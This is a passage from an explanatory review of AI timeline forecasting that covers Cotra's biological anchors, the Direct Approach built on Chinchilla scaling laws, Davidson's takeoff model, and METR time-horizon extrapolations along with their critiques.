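| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | about 10^31 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | about 3 × 10^34 |
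| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | about 10^38 |

Each horizon range covers a factor of 1,000, and the requirement is proportional to H, so moving up one range raises the requirement about a thousandfold. The medians therefore run from about 10^31 to about 10^38 for a model of the same size.

The worked results are somewhat higher than Cotra's medians, which correspond to about 10^30 FLOP per second of horizon. Her model draws K and α from wide ranges, so single values won't necessarily reproduce its output. Epoch AI's guide gives slightly different medians, 10^32 for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one. The even spacing of the horizons would imply unrounded figures near 3 × 10^31 and 3 × 10^37, in which case the two accounts rounded the same numbers in different directions.

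The formula also magnifies any error in the brain estimate. Because P is proportional to F, the training requirement grows as F × F^0.8, or F^1.8. Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude, which become about seven in the training requirement. This uncertainty alone is about as large as the gap between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians.

### Why the horizon is hard to pin down

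Horizon length (H) is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is one word for next-word prediction, but might be a year or more for running a company. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty.

Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly neural networks learn. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet in 2020 it was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Cotra thinks that to transform the economy on its own, a single model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubts that researchers could write such an efficient learning procedure by hand, and thinks they would more likely have to train a model to be good at learning, which is called meta-learning.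 Finding out which of two models learns better requires letting both learn for a while. In natural selection, the equivalent comparison between animals took whole generations, which lasted months or years.

She tests the idea on video games. People need hours to get good at an unfamiliar game, so she sets H at one hour. She assumes a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters. The formula gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. So it didn't surprise her that nobody had yet trained a model to learn new games as fast as people do. This supports her framework only weakly, since there would also be no such model if meta-learning didn't work at all.

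Developers can also shorten the horizon in several ways. They can have people judge each step of a long task without waiting for the outcome, much as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth long before the brushing makes a difference. They can also train a model to imitate experts, to learn short steps of reasoning that a program then chains together, or to learn a skill on small problems that carries over to large ones. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system learned to play it well with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its quick reactions in combat made up for mediocre strategy.

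A real task would probably mix skills with different horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mix. In one simple model that Cotra considers, a fraction q of the training data goes to skills that play out within a second. The same fraction of the remainder goes to skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from about 15 minutes to 4.4 years, and the training requirement by a factor of about 150,000. No one has measured q for a transformative task.

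*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that horizon length cannot be used in practice to estimate the requirement, for two reasons. It is hard to measure accurately, and the formula leaves out the computation saved by techniques such as curriculum learning, which starts a model on easier examples.

### The genome, a lifetime and evolution

The genome anchor keeps F at 10^16 but replaces P with the size of the human genome, about 750 million bytes, which is the best-measured number in Cotra's report. This is about 400,000 times smaller than the 3 × 10^14 parameters above, so the model needs far fewer data points. The motivation is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build brains rather than searching through all possible brains directly, and researchers might manage something similar. Because evolution's feedback came once a generation, Cotra sets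 H between one and 32 years. The median requirement is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

Cotra doubts that anyone could design such a compact network. Researchers would need to know much more about how genes build a brain, or invent a substitute that works as well. She finds the genome more plausible as a hint about how much of an ordinary network's training must have a long horizon. But she thinks the video-game example counts against both readings. A mouse has about as much genetic information as a person, so on this anchor, training a model that learns games quickly would have cost only two or three million dollars. Various groups had tried and failed to build models that learn complex skills quickly.

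For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s by 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, the time a person takes to reach peak productivity. The result is 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system, in 2019. Using this figure as the requirement assumes that machines learn as efficiently as children, but AlphaStar needed the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of play, and babies may start with knowledge from evolution, for instance about faces or how objects move. In Christiano's comparison, human products also tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. Cotra therefore raises the median to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold increase that she describes as somewhat arbitrary.

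The evolution anchor adds up the computation of all the nervous systems that have existed since neurons first appeared, about 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumes that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10^4 FLOP/s. She also assumes that about 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time. The total is

10^16 × 10^4 × 10^21 = 10^41 FLOP.

The age of nervous systems and the number of worms are facts, though biologists know them only roughly. The figure of 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm's neurons is a judgement, and so is the assumption that developers would need about as much computation as natural selection used. Cotra expects that developers could do better, because natural selection was not aimed at saving computation. An animal population grows as large as its habitat allows, even if a smaller one would have evolved intelligence just as well. Luck also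 plays a large part in which animals survive, whereas developers could design clearer tests. She still leaves the median at 10^41, partly to make up for things her calculation omits, such as the evolution of the cells that neurons came from.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the criticisms of this figure. One is that a computer would also have to simulate the environment in which animals evolved. Nuño Sempere estimates that this would add between about 5 × 10^27 FLOP and 4 × 10^29 or more. Even 4 × 10^29 would be negligible next to 10^41, but another critic, who would simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule, arrives at 10^60. Ege Erdil raises the anthropic objection that we could only be asking the question on a planet where intelligence evolved, so Earth's history may make evolving intelligence look easier than it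 is. Erdil thinks correcting for this could add up to six orders of magnitude.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on the estimate of the simulated world but gave up, because they would have had to decide how small and simple a world could still produce intelligence. They note that the estimate would then depend on speculation about what evolution could have taken rather than on what it actually took.

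Ahuja and Schmidt then based their estimate on energy. Erdil had converted the energy the Earth receives from the sun into FLOP at the Landauer limit, which gave 10^45. (Some accounts of the evolution anchor give this number, but it comes from Erdil, not Cotra.) Living things compute far less efficiently than physics allows, so Ahuja and Schmidt used biological conversion rates. The brain's rate gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and the whole body's rate gave 2 × 10^40, which they propose as the new upper bound.

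This bound may not be firm. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, or roughly 5 × 10^33 joules over a billion years. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, and at that efficiency the sunlight would power nearly 3 × 10^47 FLOP. The lower figures can't include all of that energy, so they are upper bounds only if they include a generous share of it. The revision also makes little difference to a forecast. If effective compute grows 10x a year, replacing 10^41 with 2 × 10^40 moves the date when it reaches the bound about eight months earlier.

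### Combining the anchors

Before combining her estimates, Cotra adjusts them for the fact that nobody had built transformative AI by 2020. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Companies could have afforded far more, and if a somewhat larger run had been enough to transform the economy, one of them would probably have tried it. She therefore rules out any requirement below 10^23 FLOP and leaves the probabilities above 10^27 unchanged. Between 10^23 and 10^27, the reduction shrinks steadily on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10^25 loses about half its probability. She then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

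This correction removes about 30% of the probability in the lifetime estimate and raises its median from 10^27 to 10^28. It removes about 10% from the short-horizon estimate and less than 5% from the others. The correction is reasonable, but it assumes that companies would have recognised the opportunity and known how to use it.

Cotra then assigns each hypothesis a probability of describing the cheapest way to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.

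| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | higher than the evolution estimate | 10% | 100% |

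(Epoch AI's guide gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one, the reverse of the weights in Cotra's text.)

She derived these weights from her arguments about each hypothesis and says they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. She treats the long horizon as the naive default because it assumes that developers find no shortcut around slow feedback. She gives the medium horizon the most weight because she finds it quite likely that the available shortcuts reduce H by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The short horizon would need a reduction by a factor of 100,000 or more.

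The final 10% is for the possibility that every anchor is too low. For example, training methods might be unable to find a transformative model at any scale, or the brain might be far more powerful than Carlsmith estimates. Cotra could see a case for 25%, but not for 50%. Her main reason is that AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. By her figures, training AlphaStar took less computation than one second of evolution. 10^41 FLOP would also be enough to train models more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, and she doubts that even experts can be confident about what such models couldn't do. But AI had already learned the skills she cites, and the 10% covers the possibility that it can never learn some other necessary skill this way.

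She has no way to estimate how much computation would be enough in that case, so she assumes in her model that transformative AI doesn't arrive this century. As a result, the forecast probability of transformative AI by 2100 could not exceed 90%, even with unlimited growth in computing.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. When Cotra released the report, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its numbers were "very much in flux" and that she hadn't pinned down many of the inputs well.

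### The dates and the 2022 revision

Cotra turned the requirement into dates by projecting computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress, though she had spent much less time on these inputs. According to Epoch AI's guide, she estimated a 10% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, and considered medians from about 2040 to about 2080 plausible.

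Other people can keep the framework and change the weights, as Marius Hobbhahn did in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. He thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. But he warned readers not to take his weights too literally, because he had adjusted them to account for pandemics, wars and other things outside the model.

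Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from about 18% to 35%. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) also gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. The 2022 figures were her overall views rather than the output of a new model, and she said that even her 2020 views had varied a good deal from day to day.

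She moved her dates earlier for three main reasons: AI had progressed surprisingly fast, she thought it more likely that training with a short horizon would be enough, and she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. Shifting probability from the medium horizon to the short one lowers the estimated compute requirement, because the short horizon's median requirement is about three orders of magnitude lower. Lowering the bar changed what she was forecasting, so some of the ten-year shift in the median date doesn't reflect a new belief about how soon a given AI will arrive.

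A later finding, by contrast, would modestly raise Cotra's estimate. Her report had assumed that the data requirement grows as P^0.8, but in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that it should grow in proportion to P, and they trained a model called Chinchilla on this principle. If the two rules agree for a model the size of GPT-3, the new one calls for about four times as many data points at 3 × 10^14 parameters.

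Commenters on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* raised further problems with the inputs. One gives the report's median as 22 trillion data points, about a thirtieth of the number that K = 1,700 produces in the calculation above; Cotra's published medians lie between the two. Another questions whether a brain-sized model is the right starting point. An animal can get more experience only by living longer or taking in information faster, so evolution may have favored larger brains because they make the most of scarce experience. Developers can get more data much more easily, and might match a person with a smaller model trained for longer. Others replied that a large model also learns faster from each new example, which is much of what people mean by intelligence.

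A third reader calculated from the new probabilities that if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2036, it has a 23% chance of arriving in the next four years. After 2040, however, the forecast probability rises by only ten percentage points in a decade. The reader accepted that growth in computing might slow, but doubted that anyone could know so precisely when.

By 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt thought the biological anchors had become less informative since 2020. Forecasters had seen more of what AI systems could do as those systems grew, so they had less need for a starting guess from biology.

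## Can the requirement be estimated from existing AI systems?

A forecaster can also extrapolate from the measured performance of existing models to larger ones, without comparing them to brains. Those measurements don't establish the point at which AI becomes transformative, so the forecaster has to choose it, and the forecast date depends heavily on that choice.

### From prediction error to a convincing paper

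Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats per token.

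Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind, who built Chinchilla, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. E is the loss that remains, because even a perfect predictor can't be sure what a person will write next.

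In 2021, the researcher Matthew Barnett treated a loss of about E as roughly human-level. But under this formula, a model reaches E only with infinitely many parameters and tokens, so human-level AI would require infinite compute. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, he therefore asks how close to E is close enough. He and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI set out an answer in 2023 and called it the Direct Approach.

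A hypothetical judge reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The judge starts at even odds and knows exactly how likely each is to write any given token. If a person wrote the text, each token moves the logarithm of the odds towards "person" by L − E on average. The judge therefore needs about ln(r) / (L − E) tokens to reach odds of r to 1. If L − E halves, the model can pass for a person for twice as many tokens.

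Real judges don't know the probabilities this well. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person needs s times as many tokens as the ideal judge, and call s the slowdown factor. The length of text over which the model passes for a person is then

k = s × ln(r) / (L − E).

The remaining step is to connect the gap to computation. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and for any budget C there is a best way to divide it between a larger model and more data. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, calculates that the best division leaves a gap of

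L − E = 1070 / C^0.154.

Putting the two formulas together gives the requirement:

C = (1070 × k / (s × ln r))^6.5.

Barnett's example of a transformative task is scientific research, which he simplifies to writing good research papers, so the text has to be as long as a paper. Liu supposes that human judges are ten times slower than the ideal judge and stop when the odds reach 10 to 1. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would have a gap of 0.14 nats and pass for a person for about 170 tokens, or 150 words. A typical paper of 4,000 words is 27 times as long. Passing for a person over that length would take 27^6.5 (about two billion) times as much computation, or 4 × 10^34 FLOP.

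Liu assumes that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, so this model would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. He concludes that the first AGI won't be a scaled-up GPT. That conclusion follows only if prices and methods stay as they were at the time. If effective compute grows 10x a year, developers will gain the required factor of two billion in a little over nine years.

### What the bound assumes

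The main premise of the Direct Approach is that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model reasoned worse than scientists do, its papers would contain flaws, and a good enough judge could use those flaws to identify it. The reverse doesn't hold, since a chess program that beats every grandmaster is easy to tell from a grandmaster. A model could transform science long before it wrote exactly as scientists do, and developers could find a method that needs less compute than imitation. Barnett therefore calls the resulting estimate a soft upper bound, in the same sense as in Karnofsky's defense of Cotra.

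Epoch AI thinks the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as models that predict one token at a time remain the dominant approach. Its interactive model corrects for this by moving every estimate closer to 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time. It reduces the distance in orders of magnitude to five sevenths of its original value, so 10^32 becomes 10^30. Like Cotra, Epoch AI turns a bound into a central estimate, and the size of the correction is again a judgement.

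The premise is weaker for research than for chess because a paper reports something that happened outside the text. Suppose an experiment could give any result between 1 and 10. A model that has never run the experiment can make up a plausible number, and if it picks each number as often as real experiments produce it, even the ideal judge can't tell its worthless paper from a real one. Barnett's simplification excludes fraudulent papers, but the loss his formula uses doesn't measure whether a reported result is true.

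A commenter on Barnett's post adds that an important new paper goes beyond all earlier ones, so the formula may measure only how well a model can restate what scientists already know. The commenter also questions whether E has anything to do with human writing, since it is the limit for one kind of model trained on one collection of text. Barnett replies that for a flexible enough model the limit should equal the real unpredictability of the text, but he accepts that actual models may never reach it, partly because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Liu converts the fitted E to 0.54 bits per character, while other estimates for English cluster around 0.8. Most of those other estimates are upper bounds, however, and the conversion depends on how the text is split into tokens.

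Hoffmann and colleagues also trained their models on internet text, not scientific papers. According to *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), standard scaling laws apply only to the kind of data used to fit them. A reader of *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, another posting of Barnett's essay, points out that if developers have already used nearly all scientific papers, adding other data could keep lowering the average loss without making the model better at science.

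A low loss is hard to interpret because a model can be far better than people at the task on which developers train it and far worse at nearly everything else. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) reports that people predicted the next token worse than even small models such as GPT-2-large, which couldn't do a scientist's job. This doesn't contradict the Direct Approach, since Barnett compares a model's writing with a person's, not their next-token predictions.

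The values of k and s are guesses, and the formula raises them to the power of 6.5, so a tenfold error in either changes the requirement by a factor of about three million. Epoch AI took its default for s from an internal poll with a median of 53, a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. Moving from the 15th to the 85th percentile changes the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. Moving across the 80% interval for k, from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, changes it by 13 orders of magnitude.

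Researchers could measure the slowdown factor, and Liu makes a rough attempt. In an online game called "Human or Not?", players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether they were talking to a person or a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading perhaps 30 to 50 tokens. Comparing this with what an ideal judge would have learned about GPT-4 gives a slowdown of 5 to 14. This estimate is only suggestive, because the players weren't trained judges and the game used several different models. But if the slowdown is 10 rather than 53, the requirement is about 50,000 times higher.

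With its default inputs, Epoch AI's model gave a 57% chance that developers would have enough effective compute by 2030, with a median year of 2029. *Now this is forecasting*, an explainer from the research group Convergence Analysis, reports that changing the inputs k and s to values that didn't seem wildly implausible produced completely different forecasts.

Barnett thought the Direct Approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting, though he considered the existing forecasting models even worse. His central estimate in the post was between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP with 2022 methods, and he regarded 10^40 as a reasonable hard upper bound. He based these figures partly on how long a text Chinchilla could reason over coherently. If it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post, then s was probably between 10 and 50. The formula thus extends an impression of existing AI models, which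 makes the estimate less rigorous than the mathematics makes it look, but the impression is based on something people can observe.

### How far can a fitted law be trusted?

The Direct Approach also needs the scaling law to be right. Researchers have already had to revise its best-known version twice.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. They found that developers should use most of any added computation to train larger models. With 100 times the computation, a developer would make the model about 29 times as large but use only 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, that model size and data should grow in proportion, would increase both tenfold. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same computation.

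Later researchers traced the disagreement to details of the experiments. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), one team attributed it to how Kaplan and colleagues counted the computation in a model's last layer, how long they took to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and how they tuned the training procedure for models of different sizes. Another team found that much of it came from leaving some parameters out of the count. A scaling law describes the results of a particular training recipe, and the 2020 recipe got less out of its computation than a better one would have.

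The second revision concerned Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Besiroglu's own forecast depended on this formula. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered about 240 training runs from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart. The published formula fitted those dots badly. It also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20 and two other methods in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper supported 20.

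Hoffmann and colleagues had reported that the exponent that determines how the best model size grows with computation lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably carried out fewer than 500. One of the original paper's lead authors then explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop before reaching the best fit. Rounding the published values made the formula even less accurate.

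The original practical advice still holds. The re-fitted formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* also finds the advice robust. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently recovered the data and confirmed that model size and training data should grow together. However, its interval is more than forty times as wide as the published one.

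A forecast of the requirement is much less forgiving than advice about how to train the next model. The re-fit raises E from 1.69 to 1.82, B from 411 to 2,085 and β from 0.28 to 0.37. Repeating the steps above with these values gives

L − E ≈ 2700 / C^0.178.

With the new values, Liu's 4,000-word paper needs about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^34, or 200 times less. *Now this is forecasting* also reports earlier dates from running Epoch AI's code with these values. Epoch AI's interactive model allowed for some error in the law, but it gave B a standard deviation of only 25, while the standard error of B in the re-fit is about 1,300. In Liu's example, a model can pass for a scientist over 4,000 words only if its loss is within 0.005 nats of E, and the standard error of E is 0.03. Even if developers measured their model's loss perfectly, they couldn't tell from the law whether it was close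 enough to E.

Better fitting doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of published training runs and looked for other curves that matched each set at least as well as the one the standard procedure returned. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run. The computation needed to reach the same loss differed between equally good curves by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure hadn't found the best fit. But on artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

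Liu's case requires a far longer extrapolation, since 4 × 10^34 FLOP is about 70 billion times the roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Chinchilla. The spread that Mlodozeniec and Frei found at 300 times can't be used to calculate the error at 70 billion times, but there is no reason to expect the error to be smaller.

The curve may also change shape. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Ethan Caballero and colleagues fit performance with several power laws joined at smooth breaks. With one break, the formula is

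y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f).

In this equation, y is the error and x is the computation or another measure of scale. The break comes at x = d, where the slope on a logarithmic plot changes from −c₀ to about −(c₀ + c₁), and f determines how gradual the change is. When x is much smaller than d, the last factor is almost exactly 1, so data from before the break contain almost no information about its location or the slope after it, unless the break is gradual enough that the curve has already started to bend.

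Caballero and colleagues report that their formula extrapolates quite accurately and usually needs only a few breaks. With enough breaks, though, it can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence that the next segment is right. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) concludes that even these more flexible extrapolations are inherently uncertain, and proposes predicting a range of curves instead of a single one.

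Forecasters can also extrapolate benchmark scores directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, found that a simple power law links training computation to accuracy on several popular benchmarks, as long as the ratio of data to model size stays fixed. It predicted accuracy better than the usual method of forecasting loss first and then converting it into a score. This addresses Barnett's worry that loss is a poor guide to ability, but nobody knows which benchmark score would indicate that a model is transformative.

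### One threshold or many?

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, replaced the single threshold with a distribution in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The distribution covers all the cognitive work that people were paid to do in 2022, and in his model easy tasks take less training computation to automate than hard ones. The top of the distribution is the computation needed to automate all of that work. Davidson's best guess for this was 10^36 FLOP with the methods of the time, in line with Cotra's anchors.

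He describes the spread with the effective FLOP gap, which is the FLOP needed to automate all of this work divided by the FLOP needed to automate 20% of it. His best guess for the gap was 10^4, so if full automation takes 10^36 FLOP, 20% automation takes 10^32. "Takeoff" is the time between 20% and full automation.

The spread matters because partial automation speeds up what follows:

1. Somebody completes a training run large enough to automate some tasks, and there are enough chips to run the resulting model. People who did those tasks move to the remaining ones.
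2. When AI can do about 6% of cognitive work, investors notice its value and spending on AI grows faster.
3. AI also does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and larger training runs follow sooner.

The supply of compute depends on how much is required. If the easiest tasks take less compute to automate, full automation comes sooner, even if the hardest tasks take as much as before. Under Davidson's best guesses, AI could do 20% of cognitive work in about 2036 and all of it by 2040.

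The user has to supply the top of the distribution, which the model doesn't estimate. One commenter on Barnett's post entered Barnett's central range, 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, and got dates from 2029 to 2044. Doubling the assumed return on software research narrowed the dates to between 2027 and 2033. The feedback reduces the effect of a wrong requirement, but only if AI contributes to research as much as the model assumes.

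The main critique of Davidson's model starts from an odd result. If someone assumes that the hardest tasks are a thousand times harder to automate than Davidson thought, but keeps his estimate for 20% of tasks, investors in the model notice AI about two and a half years *earlier*. According to the critique, the cause is the code, which calculates the whole distribution from the requirement for the hardest tasks (the top) and the ratio of the top to the requirement for 20% automation (the gap). With u as the seventh root of the gap, the requirement is the top divided by u^7 for 20% automation and the top divided by u^9.5 for 5%. Raising the top while keeping the 20% requirement fixed therefore lowers the 5% requirement.

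| Share of cognitive work automated | Top 10^36, gap 10^4 | Top 10^39, gap 10^7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

Stretching the distribution above 20% also stretches it below, so the easiest 5% of tasks take about 12 times less compute to automate. This doesn't follow from the hardest tasks being harder. Davidson's partial defense, as the critic reports it, is that if tasks are close together in difficulty above 20%, they may well be close together below it too. This is a reasonable guess about tasks in general, but someone who thinks only the last few tasks are unusually hard can't express that view in the model without changing the code.

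The critic rewrote the distribution so that changes at the top don't affect the early tasks, and then tried the opposite case, in which 10^32 FLOP is enough for 20% automation and some clever trick takes AI from there to 100%. In Davidson's version, full automation then comes a little over a year earlier than in his best guess. In the rewritten version, it comes 3.4 years earlier, so this implementation detail changes the forecast by about two years.

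The critic has a more general objection to Davidson's conclusion that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means an earlier date for AGI. This follows from how the model is built. When the difficulty of full automation is fixed, a wider gap between early and full automation makes early automation easier, which brings money and AI assistance sooner. In reality, whatever slows the takeoff may also delay AGI. For instance, if companies find it hard to fit AI into their work, automation slows down after 20% and AI also helps less with research. Changing one input at a time is informative only if the real causes vary independently, and Davidson doesn't argue that they do.

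Automation may also create new kinds of work. Davidson suggests including any new tasks in the requirement, but then the requirement changes over time, and the user has to forecast the future economy before running a model meant to help forecast it. The model is still useful for working out what a set of assumptions implies. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to routinely test the core assumptions of influential compute-based models in this way, with scrutiny comparable to that in climate modelling.

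### From computation to the length of tasks

Some forecasters no longer estimate a compute requirement at all. They extrapolate a direct measure of what AI systems can do, the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's researchers timed skilled people on software tasks that took between a few seconds and many hours, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve to its chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

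P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

The chance of success is one half when t = h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI works on it, and a model may finish a task in minutes that takes a person all day. It also differs from the "horizon length" in Cotra's report, which is how long a model must run during training before it gets feedback.

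METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes. By spring 2026, METR had put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so it is unclear how far the newest models have moved along the trend.

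A forecast from this trend has the same form as the one for computation. If today's horizon is h, the doubling time is d and the chosen threshold is H, then

time to threshold = d × log2(H / h).

The advantage is that the forecaster doesn't need to know how much computation the eventual system will use, because h reflects both better methods and more computation. This avoids much of Yudkowsky's objection. A new paradigm would appear as a change in the trend, although the forecaster couldn't predict that change. The trend also depends partly on the supply of computation, and if that supply grows more slowly, the horizon probably will too.

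However, using the horizon replaces the unknown requirement R with another unknown, the threshold H. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses the horizon to predict the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Its forecasters have to decide how long a task such a system could complete. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his own threshold from three years to one.

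Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, the horizon must double about 8.6 times to grow from 16 hours to three years, and 7 times to reach one year. At four months per doubling, Kokotajlo's change brings the date forward by about six months. Because the horizon is growing so fast, this effect is small compared with that of guesses about R. But METR has no tasks that take a year, and if the true threshold were far above three years, we couldn't tell from any measurement so far.

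### Does the trend speed up?

The same group's earlier model shows how an assumption about growth can hide this uncertainty. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, and a model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. Part of that model assumed a superexponential trend, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

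In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the physicist and blogger titotal pointed out what this implies. If the first doubling takes d months, the next takes 0.9 × d, the one after that 0.81 × d, and so on. The sum of infinitely many such doublings is

d / (1 − 0.9) = 10 × d.

The horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, regardless of the starting horizon. The table uses a starting horizon of 16 hours and a first doubling time of four months.

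| Threshold | Months, if every doubling takes four months | Months, if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year of work | 28 | 21 |
| 3 years of work | 34 | 24 |
| 1,000 years of work | 68 | 33 |
| Tasks of any length | never | 40 |

In the last column, the forecast barely depends on the threshold or on the evidence about today's systems. Even if the horizon were one second instead of 16 hours, AI would still reach one year of work in about 36 months. The result comes almost entirely from the assumption that each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage, and titotal found the arguments for that assumption weak. He also showed that quite different curves fit the historical points about equally well and then diverge, much as Mlodozeniec and Frei later found for scaling laws.

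Titotal also criticized how the forecasters had built and presented the model. For example, a curve they had fitted to benchmark results had no effect on the simulation. He didn't object to rough models as such, but thought this one looked far more rigorous than it was and that people shouldn't base major decisions on it.

Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, accepted several of the errors and revised it, but defended the accelerating trend. He argued that an AI that could do everything a person can would have no maximum task length, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point rise faster than any steady exponential. He also thought that going from one-year to two-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. He answered the concern about decisions by saying that people have to act on some view of the timing, and that a flawed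 model can still improve on intuition.

The argument about unlimited tasks is sound, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. A trend could stay exponential for another ten doublings and then accelerate sharply. The faster doubling that METR has measured since 2024 is some evidence for Lifland's view, though a single change from one steady rate to a faster one would produce similar data.

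The AI Futures Project released a successor, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It makes the time horizon depend on effective compute, so a slowdown in chips or spending also slows the horizon's growth. As in Davidson's model, AI that automates coding speeds up research, which raises effective compute further. The new model initially gave later dates for full automation of coding than its predecessor, mainly because the AI Futures Project expected less help from AI before that point. Users can still choose how strongly the doublings accelerate and what horizon counts as an automated coder, and the data only weakly constrain both choices.

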